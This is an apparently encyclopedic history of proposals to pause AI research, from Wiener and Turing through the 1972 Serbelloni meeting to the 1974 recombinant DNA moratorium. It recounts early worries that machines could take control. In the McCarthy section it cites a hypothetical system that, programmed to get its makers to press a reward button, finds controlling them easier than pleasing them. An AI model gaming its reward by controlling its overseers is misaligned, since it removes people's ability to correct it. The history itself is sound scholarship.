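# Pausing AI research: the history of the debate and of self-governance by AI researchers

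## Early warnings about machine intelligence and the meaning of a research pause, 1947–1965

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do. Since the late 1940s, before the field had a name, some of the mathematicians and engineers closest to it have warned that such machines could escape human control. Later researchers proposed stopping the work, either temporarily or permanently. Others replied that stopping was unnecessary, premature or impossible.

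Throughout the debate, a central question has been whether researchers can stop or limit their own work when they believe it may become dangerous. A field practises self-governance when its researchers or their institutions set and enforce rules on their own work without a law requiring them to.

### Four kinds of restraint

People use "pause" loosely for different kinds of restraint, and evidence that one kind works is only weak evidence that another does. A moratorium is an agreed or ordered stop to a defined kind of research, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Biologists followed one in 1974–75 on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA from different organisms joined in the laboratory.

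Relinquishment means permanently giving up a line of research because of what it could lead to. The English novelist Samuel Butler wanted this for machinery in general. In an 1863 essay, he predicted that machines would come to rule the world and called for "war to the death" against every one of them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) begins a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI with this essay.

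A conditional commitment is a promise to stop or slow down if a stated danger sign or capability appears. For example, a company might promise to stop training an AI model if tests show that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A publication rule allows the research but limits who learns the results. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener adopted such a rule in 1947, when he announced that he would no longer publish work that could do damage in the wrong hands.

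A moratorium or relinquishment stops work immediately, a conditional commitment stops it only when its condition is met, and a publication rule may never stop laboratory work.

### The field around 1960

The computer scientist John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 (Kahn 2024, *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*). A few years later the field still consisted of a small number of groups, and Hong (2004) lists many of their projects in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*. Frank Rosenblatt had built the Perceptron, a machine modelled on networks of nerve cells. McCarthy, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was trying to write a program that could reason verbally, and other MIT researchers were working on a pattern recogniser called Pandemonium. The Raytheon Company had a problem-solving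 machine, and the US Air Force had one that could tell reward from punishment. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon worked on reasoning programs at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation. In Britain a few individuals worked in the field, including Donald Michie and I. J. Good, who had both broken codes with Alan Turing during the war.

Governments paid for most of this work, often through their armed forces. Hong traces computers, information science and cybernetics to military problems of the Second World War and finds that their link to the military was still strong well into the 1960s. The US Navy's research office supported the Perceptron, and from 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for Project MAC, a large shared computer system at MIT. The main exception was IBM, where Arthur Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts).

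A few dozen people could have agreed to hold back the research, or a few officials could have required them to, but those officials were funding it because they wanted its results.

### Wiener's refusal, 1947

Wiener taught mathematics at MIT. In his wartime research he had developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, an article on scientists and military work. Such problems led him to cybernetics, his name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

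After the war, a research scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the government's National Defense Research Committee. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that scholars had by custom given information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that doing so was not necessarily innocent. He argued that spreading knowledge of a weapon made it practically certain that someone would use it, and that guided missiles were good only for killing foreign civilians indiscriminately. He therefore did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

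He wanted the person who did the work to make the decision, and he was not calling for official secrecy. "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate," he wrote. He thought official secrecy would end in "the total irresponsibility of the scientist" if wartime habits continued into peace.

Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop the engineer from requesting the paper from the government, which owned it, and he called his own protest *pro forma*. He asked only that his colleagues know about the letter, so that they could make "their own independent decisions" in similar cases.

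It is hard to tell how many did so. The *Atlantic*'s editor introduced Wiener's indignation as typical of many American scientists who had served in the war, but named no others. In April, Fenwick (1947), writing in the socialist weekly *Labor Action* under the title *Pure Science*, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and thought most scientists were content with their new public esteem and larger salaries.

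The letter concerned missiles rather than thinking machines, and Wiener was more resigned about his own field. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) told his fellow researchers that they could not suppress the new techniques. If the scrupulous held back, the subject would pass to the least responsible engineers. The best they could do was to make sure that a large public understood where the work was heading, and to keep their own efforts to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. This is an early version of what later debates call the race argument, the claim that stopping is useless or harmful because someone else will continue. Wiener had just refused to help with missile work himself, but he did so to avoid personal complicity and never supposed that his refusal would slow the technology down.

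Norbert Wiener tried to warn the people whom automatic machinery would affect. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union. He explained that he had repeatedly tried to get in touch because the social consequences of such machinery were so great (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*).

### Turing expects the machines to take control, 1951

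Alan Turing had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936. In his BBC radio talk *Can digital computers think?*, broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) argued that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, humanity would feel greatly humbled. He judged this danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

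Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, people should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

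Turing did not ask his colleagues to do anything about this. He predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, and said they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He had already addressed two objections to building intelligent machines in a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, the British government institute that had employed him to design a computer. One was that people cannot bear the thought of intellectual rivals, and the other was that building such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". He wrote that both objections were "purely emotional" and did not really need refuting.

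The closest thing to a call for scientists to withdraw came from Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk. In 1949 he wrote to *The Times* urging "responsible scientists" to be quick to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme.

Scholars still dispute how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, called the talk of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff", while others read it as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who thought nothing could compete with their abilities. Either way, the novel he cited is relevant to the question of restraint, because the people of Butler's *Erewhon* have destroyed their advanced machines for fear of being overtaken. Turing repeated Butler's idea of machines taking control but did not mention their destruction.

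### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

Wiener's fullest warning began as a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959 and appeared in the association's journal, *Science*, the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) set out to refute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

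Wiener's counter-example was the checkers program. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed weights to things like pieces gained or lost and picks the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviews past games and adjusts the weights to fit those that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, Wiener reported, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not foreseen.

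He then turned to speed. People may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but they may need far longer to understand it than the machine needs to finish its task. Their criticism would then come too late, like a driver's reaction after the car has hit the wall. To prevent disaster, human understanding had to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance. A switch was not enough, because the operators might lack the information to know when to use it.

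The third part of Wiener's argument was that when a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, people had better make certain beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". He retold the story of the monkey's paw, a talisman that grants a father's wish for £200 as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He also wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games might win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival, if the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted.

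He also did not think greater intelligence would solve the problem. He wrote that people want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

Despite these warnings, Wiener made only a mild request of other scientists. He attacked the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers the better, and asked researchers to use their full imagination to consider where those powers might lead. He did not ask anyone to stop. His demand that understanding keep pace with performance could have been the basis of a conditional commitment not to run machines that their operators no longer understood, but he did not draw up such a rule.

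Newspapers covered the lecture. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces some of the coverage, including the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil" and a later one in which IBM experts assured readers that electronic brains posed no threat. The chief expert was Arthur Samuel, who worked on checkers, the field that had supplied Wiener's best evidence.

Samuel's rebuttal appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In an extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, it outputs only what someone has put into it. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" under rules the programmer has specified. Samuel held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe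 either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

Samuel's argument has some force against the fear that machines will form wishes of their own, but much less against the rest of Wiener's case. Wiener's bottle factory has no will, and it ruins its owner by carrying out his intention exactly as he specified it. Wiener had brought in the genies and talismans because they take people literally, as the machines Samuel described do. Samuel also conceded a good deal by allowing for "subsidiary intentions", because a programmer who writes the rules for deriving them may not foresee what they will be.

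Samuel was no less critical of Wiener's warnings two decades later. In comments published in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an article that Wiener had written in the early 1950s as level-headed. In that article, Wiener had seen no danger of "an independent will" in machines and had expected them to remain far simpler than the brain. Samuel called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified". But Samuel also acknowledged that Wiener's early calm had rested partly on the mistaken belief that computers would always be severely limited.

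### Good's intelligence explosion, 1959–1965

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had been Turing's wartime assistant, expected more from machines than Wiener did and feared them less. The best-known statement of his view is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he published while holding research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, as History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* notes. The argument is short:

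1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

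The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. Even if a machine can improve on its makers' design, the next improvement could be small or take a long time. Progress may level off if each round of redesign is harder than the one before.

Good had already sketched a route to the intelligence explosion in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so he reasoned that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would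 then develop at an "explosive" rate, by which he meant faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave the world with machines "merely fantastically useful" for tasks such as retrieving information, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. One of the book's associate editors cautioned that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

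In a 1959 paper that lukeprog quotes, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, since several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one first, the two machines would confer and decide to join together.

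None of this led Good to call for a pause. He opened the 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." According to an essay on Gizmodo, people who quote Good usually leave out both that sentence and his proviso about docility. The sentence is a reason to hurry, but the proviso makes the benefit depend on a machine docile enough to explain how to keep it under control, and Good had no method for making one. In 1970 he called for an association to consider the implications, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Michie took up the 1965 paper in 1972, when AI researchers met to discuss the dangers.

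### "You can never stop these things"

Most people at the time met these ideas as part of a much broader worry about automation and jobs. Hong reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. Oliver Selfridge, the inventor of Pandemonium, wrote the essay printed directly after Good's in the 1962 volume. Its subject was unemployment, which he proposed, not altogether seriously, to treat as a hard job deserving high pay. In October 1964 the business magazine *Fortune* ran a long feature on the field, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which began with the old fear that human inventions might destroy their makers. Burck's own concern, as Kahn summarises it, was that people would let computers make their important decisions for them.

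The idea of stopping came from journalists. On 24 February 1964, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* in U.S. News & World Report carried an interview with Wiener alongside another article. For that article, the magazine had asked Robert Fano, the director of Project MAC, about halting computer technology before it was too late. "You can never stop these things," Fano answered. He compared it to trying to keep a river from flowing to the sea. One could build dams and waterworks to control the flow, but anyone who tried to stop it would drown. He added that the computer was not at fault, and that nobody would ban knives because knives can kill. Fano stated as fact that technology could not be stopped but gave no evidence, and he had an interest in the matter because he ran one of the largest computing projects in the country.

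Wiener's answers were less clear-cut. Asked whether it was too late to halt the drive towards automation, he called what had happened "an irreversible piece of knowledge", like the fruit that Adam and Eve ate, and said people could never destroy the possibility of using computers. Yet when the interviewer asked how anyone could restrain further automation, he replied that "more than once, advance has been restrained in the past." Asked about the Soviet Union, he listed computing institutes in eight cities and judged the Russians slightly behind in hardware and ahead in theory, but he did not use this as a reason to hurry.

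He gave no example of past restraint, only a general remark about weapons: "It isn't necessary, if we make a new weapon, to use it immediately." This supports holding back the use of a machine after someone has built it, but not pausing the research.

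## The 1972 Villa Serbelloni meeting on the social effects of machine intelligence

From 11 to 15 June 1972, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni, a conference centre on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss what machine intelligence might do to society. Wiener, Turing and Good had each speculated or warned about this on his own. At the meeting, some of the field's leading researchers discussed the dangers of their work together, but they recommended no limits on it. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from unpublished papers in New York and London.

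### Two years of preparation

Donald Michie, who directed a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, organised the meeting. He approached the Rockefeller Foundation, the American charity that ran the centre, in August 1970, and secured the money and the villa after almost two years of letters.

In April 1971 Michie's plan covered only "possible threats to man", such as unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellect. His title was *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*, which he had changed to *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research* by the time the group met. The new title no longer implies that researchers have duties, and it can cover good effects as well as bad ones. Powell regards the change as a significant move from moral questions towards prediction.

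Michie had written nothing substantial on the subject, so to justify the conference he sent the foundation a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, an experimental psychologist who had helped found the Edinburgh department before leaving for Bristol. Gregory argued that the social effects would depend on what kind of intelligence the machines had, and that serious harm often starts where nobody is looking. His example was the horse-drawn bus, which encouraged builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where people fell ill. He also discussed the prospect of a machine judge, and held that measuring outcomes could not settle such a case because the question was a moral one. Jacob Bronowski, whom the foundation consulted, replied that a conference of the same standard as the paper certainly deserved support. Gregory did not go to Italy.

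For the other background papers, Michie chose Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, two technical papers that did not mention society, and a new article by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who objected to the habit of relying on computer scientists to protect the public from computers. He left out Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*.

Five of the ten participants came from universities: Michie, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, and Cordell Green and John McCarthy of Stanford. (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but he had moved to Stanford in 1962.) Four came from companies: Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will of IBM and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric. Taylor had spent five years at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh,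 a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject, whom Michie wanted as a "lay assessor".

Michie thought the group was varied, but William Olson, the villa's director, wrote afterwards that it had badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie of Strathclyde University, was the one psychologist there. Michie had insisted that she was a full member of the conference, but Olson counted her among the wives, and Green's write-up does not mention her.

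### The group's fears and remedies

Green's outline of the discussion remained unpublished. Among the dangers he listed were:

- a loss of freedom as people hand decisions over to machines
- a loss of control over complex systems that people can no longer understand
- automatic networks that run a city's services and disregard human values
- help for "political megalomaniacs"
- "democratic tyranny", through better techniques for detecting, persuading and coercing people
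- "cut-throat competition" between countries in machine intelligence.

The group could not agree whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computer systems into "mixed societies".

The fear of losing control through lack of understanding is a shorter version of Wiener's 1960 argument. The other fears are mostly about what governments and ambitious individuals would do with the machines, a subject Good and Turing had said little about.

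Green recorded some remedies too. The state might guard against the megalomaniacs by monitoring and controlling access to large databases, and by identifying critical points in society at which to monitor. This is in tension with the group's fear of democratic tyranny, because it would give the state more power to watch people. The group proposed research on programs that could understand other programs, as a remedy for systems that nobody understood. Green also suggested that computers might filter and validate proposals for new policies.

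Most of this amounted to more research, and the controls on databases applied to their users. Powell finds that the participants largely refused to consider whether their fears should lead them to limit their own work.

At the end of the meeting, the group signed a joint conclusion and shared it with the foundation. They wrote that computer science and automation were already having "increasingly important social consequences" and that machine intelligence needed more time to be "developed to any significant degree". They did not call for action or promise further work.

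The group postponed action to a future point that Powell calls arbitrary, and she quotes no passage in which they said what progress would be enough. Even if they thought the question premature, they could have made a very mild conditional commitment, such as agreeing to meet again once a program could do some specified task.

Michie (1973) gave the public a shorter account in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article in *Nature*. He described how computer networks might come to run a city's telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals. He expected most of this to happen anyway, through ordinary improvements in computing. Planning and decision-making abilities would probably come later, as a by-product of AI research on robots for space and the oceans. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. He suggested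 countering this with audits of computer programs, research on programs that understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems.

The article in *Nature* presents a technical problem with a technical remedy, and does not mention the political dangers on Green's list (megalomaniacs, tyranny and international competition). It does discuss the benefits. Michie hoped that intelligent factories could bring back the variety of hand-made goods, and that hobbyists might build their own houses or publish their own writing.

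### Michie's survey

Michie gave the participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked how many years, on a scale from five to fifty, machines would take to reach roughly adult human intelligence. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would improve or "atrophy" as a result, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". Powell describes the questions but not the answers, so it is unclear whether the five days of discussion changed anyone's mind.

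In 1972, a larger group of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field filled in a survey, and Michie published the results in *Nature*. He said so little about the method that *Michie Survey*, a later summary by AI Impacts, leaves open whether he ran the survey himself. Powell, who found the questionnaire in the Rockefeller archive, says that Michie did run it, using the same questionnaire he had used in Italy.

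Michie published the forecasts only as a graph. The head counts appear in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a later study of forecasts about AI:

| Years until machines reach adult human level | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The counts add up to 63, so four people apparently skipped the question. Nearly three-quarters of those who answered chose fifty years or more. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that this group does not deserve early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism.

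The respondents were more divided about the risk of machines taking over human affairs. Michie reported that about half of those who answered thought the risk "negligible", and that most of the rest thought it "substantial", with a few choosing "overwhelming". He did not say how many people answered, and the question did not give a date or define a takeover. Since so few respondents expected human-level machines soon, many of those who saw a serious risk probably thought it was distant. Most of the sample also expected success in the field to enrich human culture.

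### McCarthy's argument for waiting

John McCarthy drew the practical conclusion from a view like this. He stated it most plainly in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memo he wrote in May 1973 for a meeting about ARPA's support for AI.

McCarthy was sure that machines would eventually do every intellectual task that people can do, faster and more reliably. He was also sure that people could keep such machines from getting "out of hand" if they wanted to. He reasoned that they would want to, because an uncontrollable machine would give no one an advantage, even in a conflict. In this respect he thought AI less dangerous than nuclear or biological technology. He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" would use it successfully.

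Yet there was "little that can or should be done about this now", because technology for keeping AI under control should be based on a better understanding of intelligence. Nobody had that understanding yet, and McCarthy did not expect it soon. He compared the difficulty to that of using DNA to design an artificial animal that would have specified properties and breed true.

This is an early and unusually clear version of the deferral argument, which holds that it is too early to act because the technology is distant or poorly understood. The argument is strong as a point about engineering. Researchers later largely abandoned the logic-based methods of the 1970s for neural networks, and Powell notes that the harms the Serbelloni group predicted came about through methods it had not considered. Safeguards designed for the programs of 1973 might have been useless by the time anyone needed them.

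But McCarthy's reason covers only technical safeguards. Nobody needs a theory of intelligence to decide who should watch for progress or discuss which results would justify stopping. His claim that no one would gain from an uncontrollable machine also assumes that its builders could recognise one in advance. A country racing a rival might risk building one, and "cut-throat competition" was on Green's list from the year before.

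The argument also depends on people understanding intelligence before they build it. McCarthy knew they might build it first. In the remarks he prepared for Serbelloni in April 1972, he mentioned that a system might improve itself in ways no human understood, and he thought this might be dangerous without precautions. If its makers programmed it to get them to press a reward button, controlling them might be easier than pleasing them. He set the problem aside because existing attempts were too primitive to do harm. In the same remarks he guessed that human-level machines might take five hundred years, or only five. If they took only five, waiting would be safe only if someone noticed in time that the systems were no longer too primitive to do harm, and he did not suggest who that might be.

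In a passage that Powell quotes, McCarthy also hoped that AI would help people "understand the consequences of alternate policies much better" than they already did. One of the first things to ask an intelligent machine would be how best to use it. As with Good's docile machine, people would have to trust the machine before it could advise them on whether to do so.

McCarthy still held the same opinion two years later. In a revised memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975), he added that researchers had had "considerable success" in programming the mechanisms they understood. He left the passage on control unchanged.

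Sources disagree about whether McCarthy went to Italy. Margaret Boden wrote in her 2016 book *AI: Its Nature and Future* that he refused to join the meeting because he thought it too early to speculate. Powell says this is wrong, citing the Rockefeller Foundation's papers on the meeting, in which he appears as an expert speaker. Powell is very probably right, because those papers date from the time and Boden was writing more than forty years later. Boden's account may reflect a real reluctance, since McCarthy had told Michie in April that he doubted the conference would be of much use. Powell also attributes the words "too early to speculate" to McCarthy, but she takes them from Boden's book, not from the archive. They summarize his position poorly, because he speculated quite freely about intelligent machines but thought it too early to do anything about them.

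### Threatened funding or distant machines

Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous" and does not accept that the group held back simply because the machines were far off. She gives two other reasons why it held back: the researchers feared for their funding, and they had so much faith in the technology that they expected it to solve the problems it caused.

Powell's evidence on funding is mostly about Michie. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of Britain's university research, had asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the country's work on AI. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, cites letters about the review from September 1971 onwards. Michie was defiant, writing in February 1972 that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Powell argues that by the time Michie settled the agenda for Serbelloni, he knew that the report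 would soon move money away from his research. This could explain why a conference about threats came to cover benefits as well.

The dates make this link uncertain. Lighthill (1973), in *Artificial Intelligence*, dated his survey July 1972, a month after the meeting. Michie wrote a response in August and headed it "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'". In June he had good reason to fear the verdict, but he had probably not read it. The new title may also simply have come from Gregory's paper, "Social implications of intelligent machines", which the foundation's advisers were reading in June 1971, three months before the first of those letters. Powell claims only that the report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities.

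Lighthill's review also explains little about the other participants. Several knew of it. Green, McCarthy, Michie and Robinson are on the list, reproduced by Agar, of people whom Lighthill thanked or consulted, and Landin was on an earlier list of people to approach. But the review concerned British research, and of these five only Michie and Landin worked in Britain. Powell points to a wider decline in government money for basic research in the United States as well. McCarthy had funding to lose, since by June 1973 ARPA was helping to pay about two-thirds of the 128 people in his laboratory.

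His 1973 memo, however, would be an odd thing to write if he was protecting his budget. He told a meeting about ARPA's support that progress in theory had been "disappointingly slow" and that nobody could define a programme with a good chance of producing high intelligence by a given date. He had said much the same in his remarks for Serbelloni a year earlier, and the simplest explanation is that he believed it.

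The state of the technology also supported his view. Michie's *Nature* article describes what machines could do at the time. In Edinburgh they could pack simple objects, recognise a few things by sight and stack rings on pegs. A robot at Stanford could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws without using vision. Some programs did well in narrow areas. DENDRAL, for example, beat postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compounds. But Michie thought it would be much harder to build a machine that could go to the tobacconist and back than one that could guide a spacecraft to the Moon. The spacecraft's computer dealt with a simple and predictable world, whereas on the way to the shop the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues,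 1973) likewise started from the premise that machines were "still remote" from human-level thought.

The plainer explanation is enough to account for the lack of urgency about the risk of a takeover. Competent people saw no urgency because they thought the machines were decades away, and they said this both to their funders and in a poll that appears to have been anonymous.

It does not work for the rest of Green's list. A government needs no human-level machine to search a large database for its opponents, and Michie himself expected the urban networks to arrive through conventional computing. These dangers were close enough in 1972 that the group could have suggested particular controls, but it recommended nothing. McCarthy's reason was that he expected the AI of the near future to matter no more than other advances in productivity, and less than putting computer terminals in people's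 homes. The evidence does not make clear whether the others agreed with him, worried about money or just wanted to get on with their research, and Powell says that only further work on each participant can show how the motives combined.

### The Lighthill report and Michie's failed attempts to meet again

Lighthill recommended moving money away from "building robots" and towards industrial and biomedical uses of computing, and he especially criticized Michie's work. Agar traces this to Lighthill's lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also finds that the council had steered the supposedly independent report in advance. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the effect was "seismic", and money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, the third founder of the Edinburgh department, took Lighthill's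 side and left for Sussex. Michie was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. In 1982, Lighthill noted with satisfaction that Edinburgh's AI work was going well now that Michie had "moved to the sidelines".

A research council sharply reduced AI research in one country within a few years of Robert Fano's remark that nobody could stop such things. It acted because it doubted that the work was useful, not because of any danger. The cut did not affect the laboratories in America, where most of the Serbelloni group worked.

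During these years Michie was trying to bring the group back together. He had presented the meeting in *Nature* as an early stage of a study that would take "a number of years". In 1973 he asked for £4,000 to spend two years on the study with the same working party. He also wanted to hear more witnesses on education and politics, which he admitted the group had treated "superficially". Balfour advised against the plan because there "seemed rather little support" among the others.

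Michie then planned a second conference, on the Greek island of Spetsai, for 1974. He tried again for 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money or participants. As his colleagues lost interest, he looked elsewhere for what he called "broadening influences". He invited Michael Hurst, who taught history and politics at Oxford, and Shirley Williams, a minister in the Labour government. He separated the Spetsai meeting from the field's regular Machine Intelligence Workshop to suit these guests. In 1977 he raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad, hoping for cooperation between East and West.

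Michie also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would include the social effects of AI. The only preliminary reading he set was the forecasting study by Firschein and colleagues, who had asked experts in the field when various AI products would appear and how desirable they would be. His plans were the closest anyone in this group came to founding the association that Good had called for in 1970. By the mid-1970s, the group member he mainly wrote to about the subject was Balfour, the banker.

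## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–1975 as a model for AI

While Donald Michie was trying to arrange a second conference on the social effects of machine intelligence, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments. In July 1974, eleven of them asked colleagues around the world to put off certain work with recombinant DNA. The pause lasted seven months, with no known breaches. People who discuss pausing AI research often cite it as a precedent, and AI researchers have since held meetings at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the moratorium ended.

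### An experiment with a tumour virus

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from two organisms and joining the pieces, then put the result into a living cell, usually a bacterium. One of the pieces is a vector, such as a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their own chromosome. As the bacteria multiply, they copy the foreign genes along with the vector, which biologists call cloning the genes.

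Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use the technique to study SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer. His student Janet Mertz planned to join SV40's genes to a plasmid and grow them in the bacterium *E. coli*. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in the summer of 1971. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, objected at once because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and an escaped strain might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. He urged Berg to end the work. Mertz, who already had doubts about genetic engineering, told Berg she would not continue. Berg saw no real danger at first, but after talking to colleagues he also decided against putting SV40 into bacteria.

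Biologists in Europe were discussing the same worries. Berg lectured on his SV40 research at a summer school in Sicily that year. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes him recalling that about eighty people drank beer until midnight and argued over the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering.

Berg's decision applied only to his own laboratory, and the technique was too laborious for most others to copy. That changed in 1973, when Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) developed a much simpler method that needed only one enzyme. With another of Berg's students, John Morrow, they put genes from an African frog into *E. coli*, which copied them. The new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything", said Berg, quoted in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Scientists began asking for the materials, and when Berg asked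 callers about the hazards, he found that they had not thought about them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up.

Boyer described the method at a conference on nucleic acids in June 1973. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy formed a committee chaired by Berg. The committee met at MIT in April 1974 and decided to ask for a halt.

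### The Berg letter

The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Cohen and Boyer signed it, as did James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, so the people proposing the halt included those best placed to do the experiments. In the letter, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

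- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This type included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
- **Type 2:** linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

They asked scientists to weigh carefully any plans to put animal DNA into bacteria, as in the experiment with the frog genes, but did not ask them to defer such work. Their concern was that many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee that would test the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

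The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place as a result. The deferral had no fixed end date, since it was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. In practice, the planned meeting served as a deadline. Watson suggested announcing the meeting in the letter, partly to limit the delay.

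### Asilomar and graded containment

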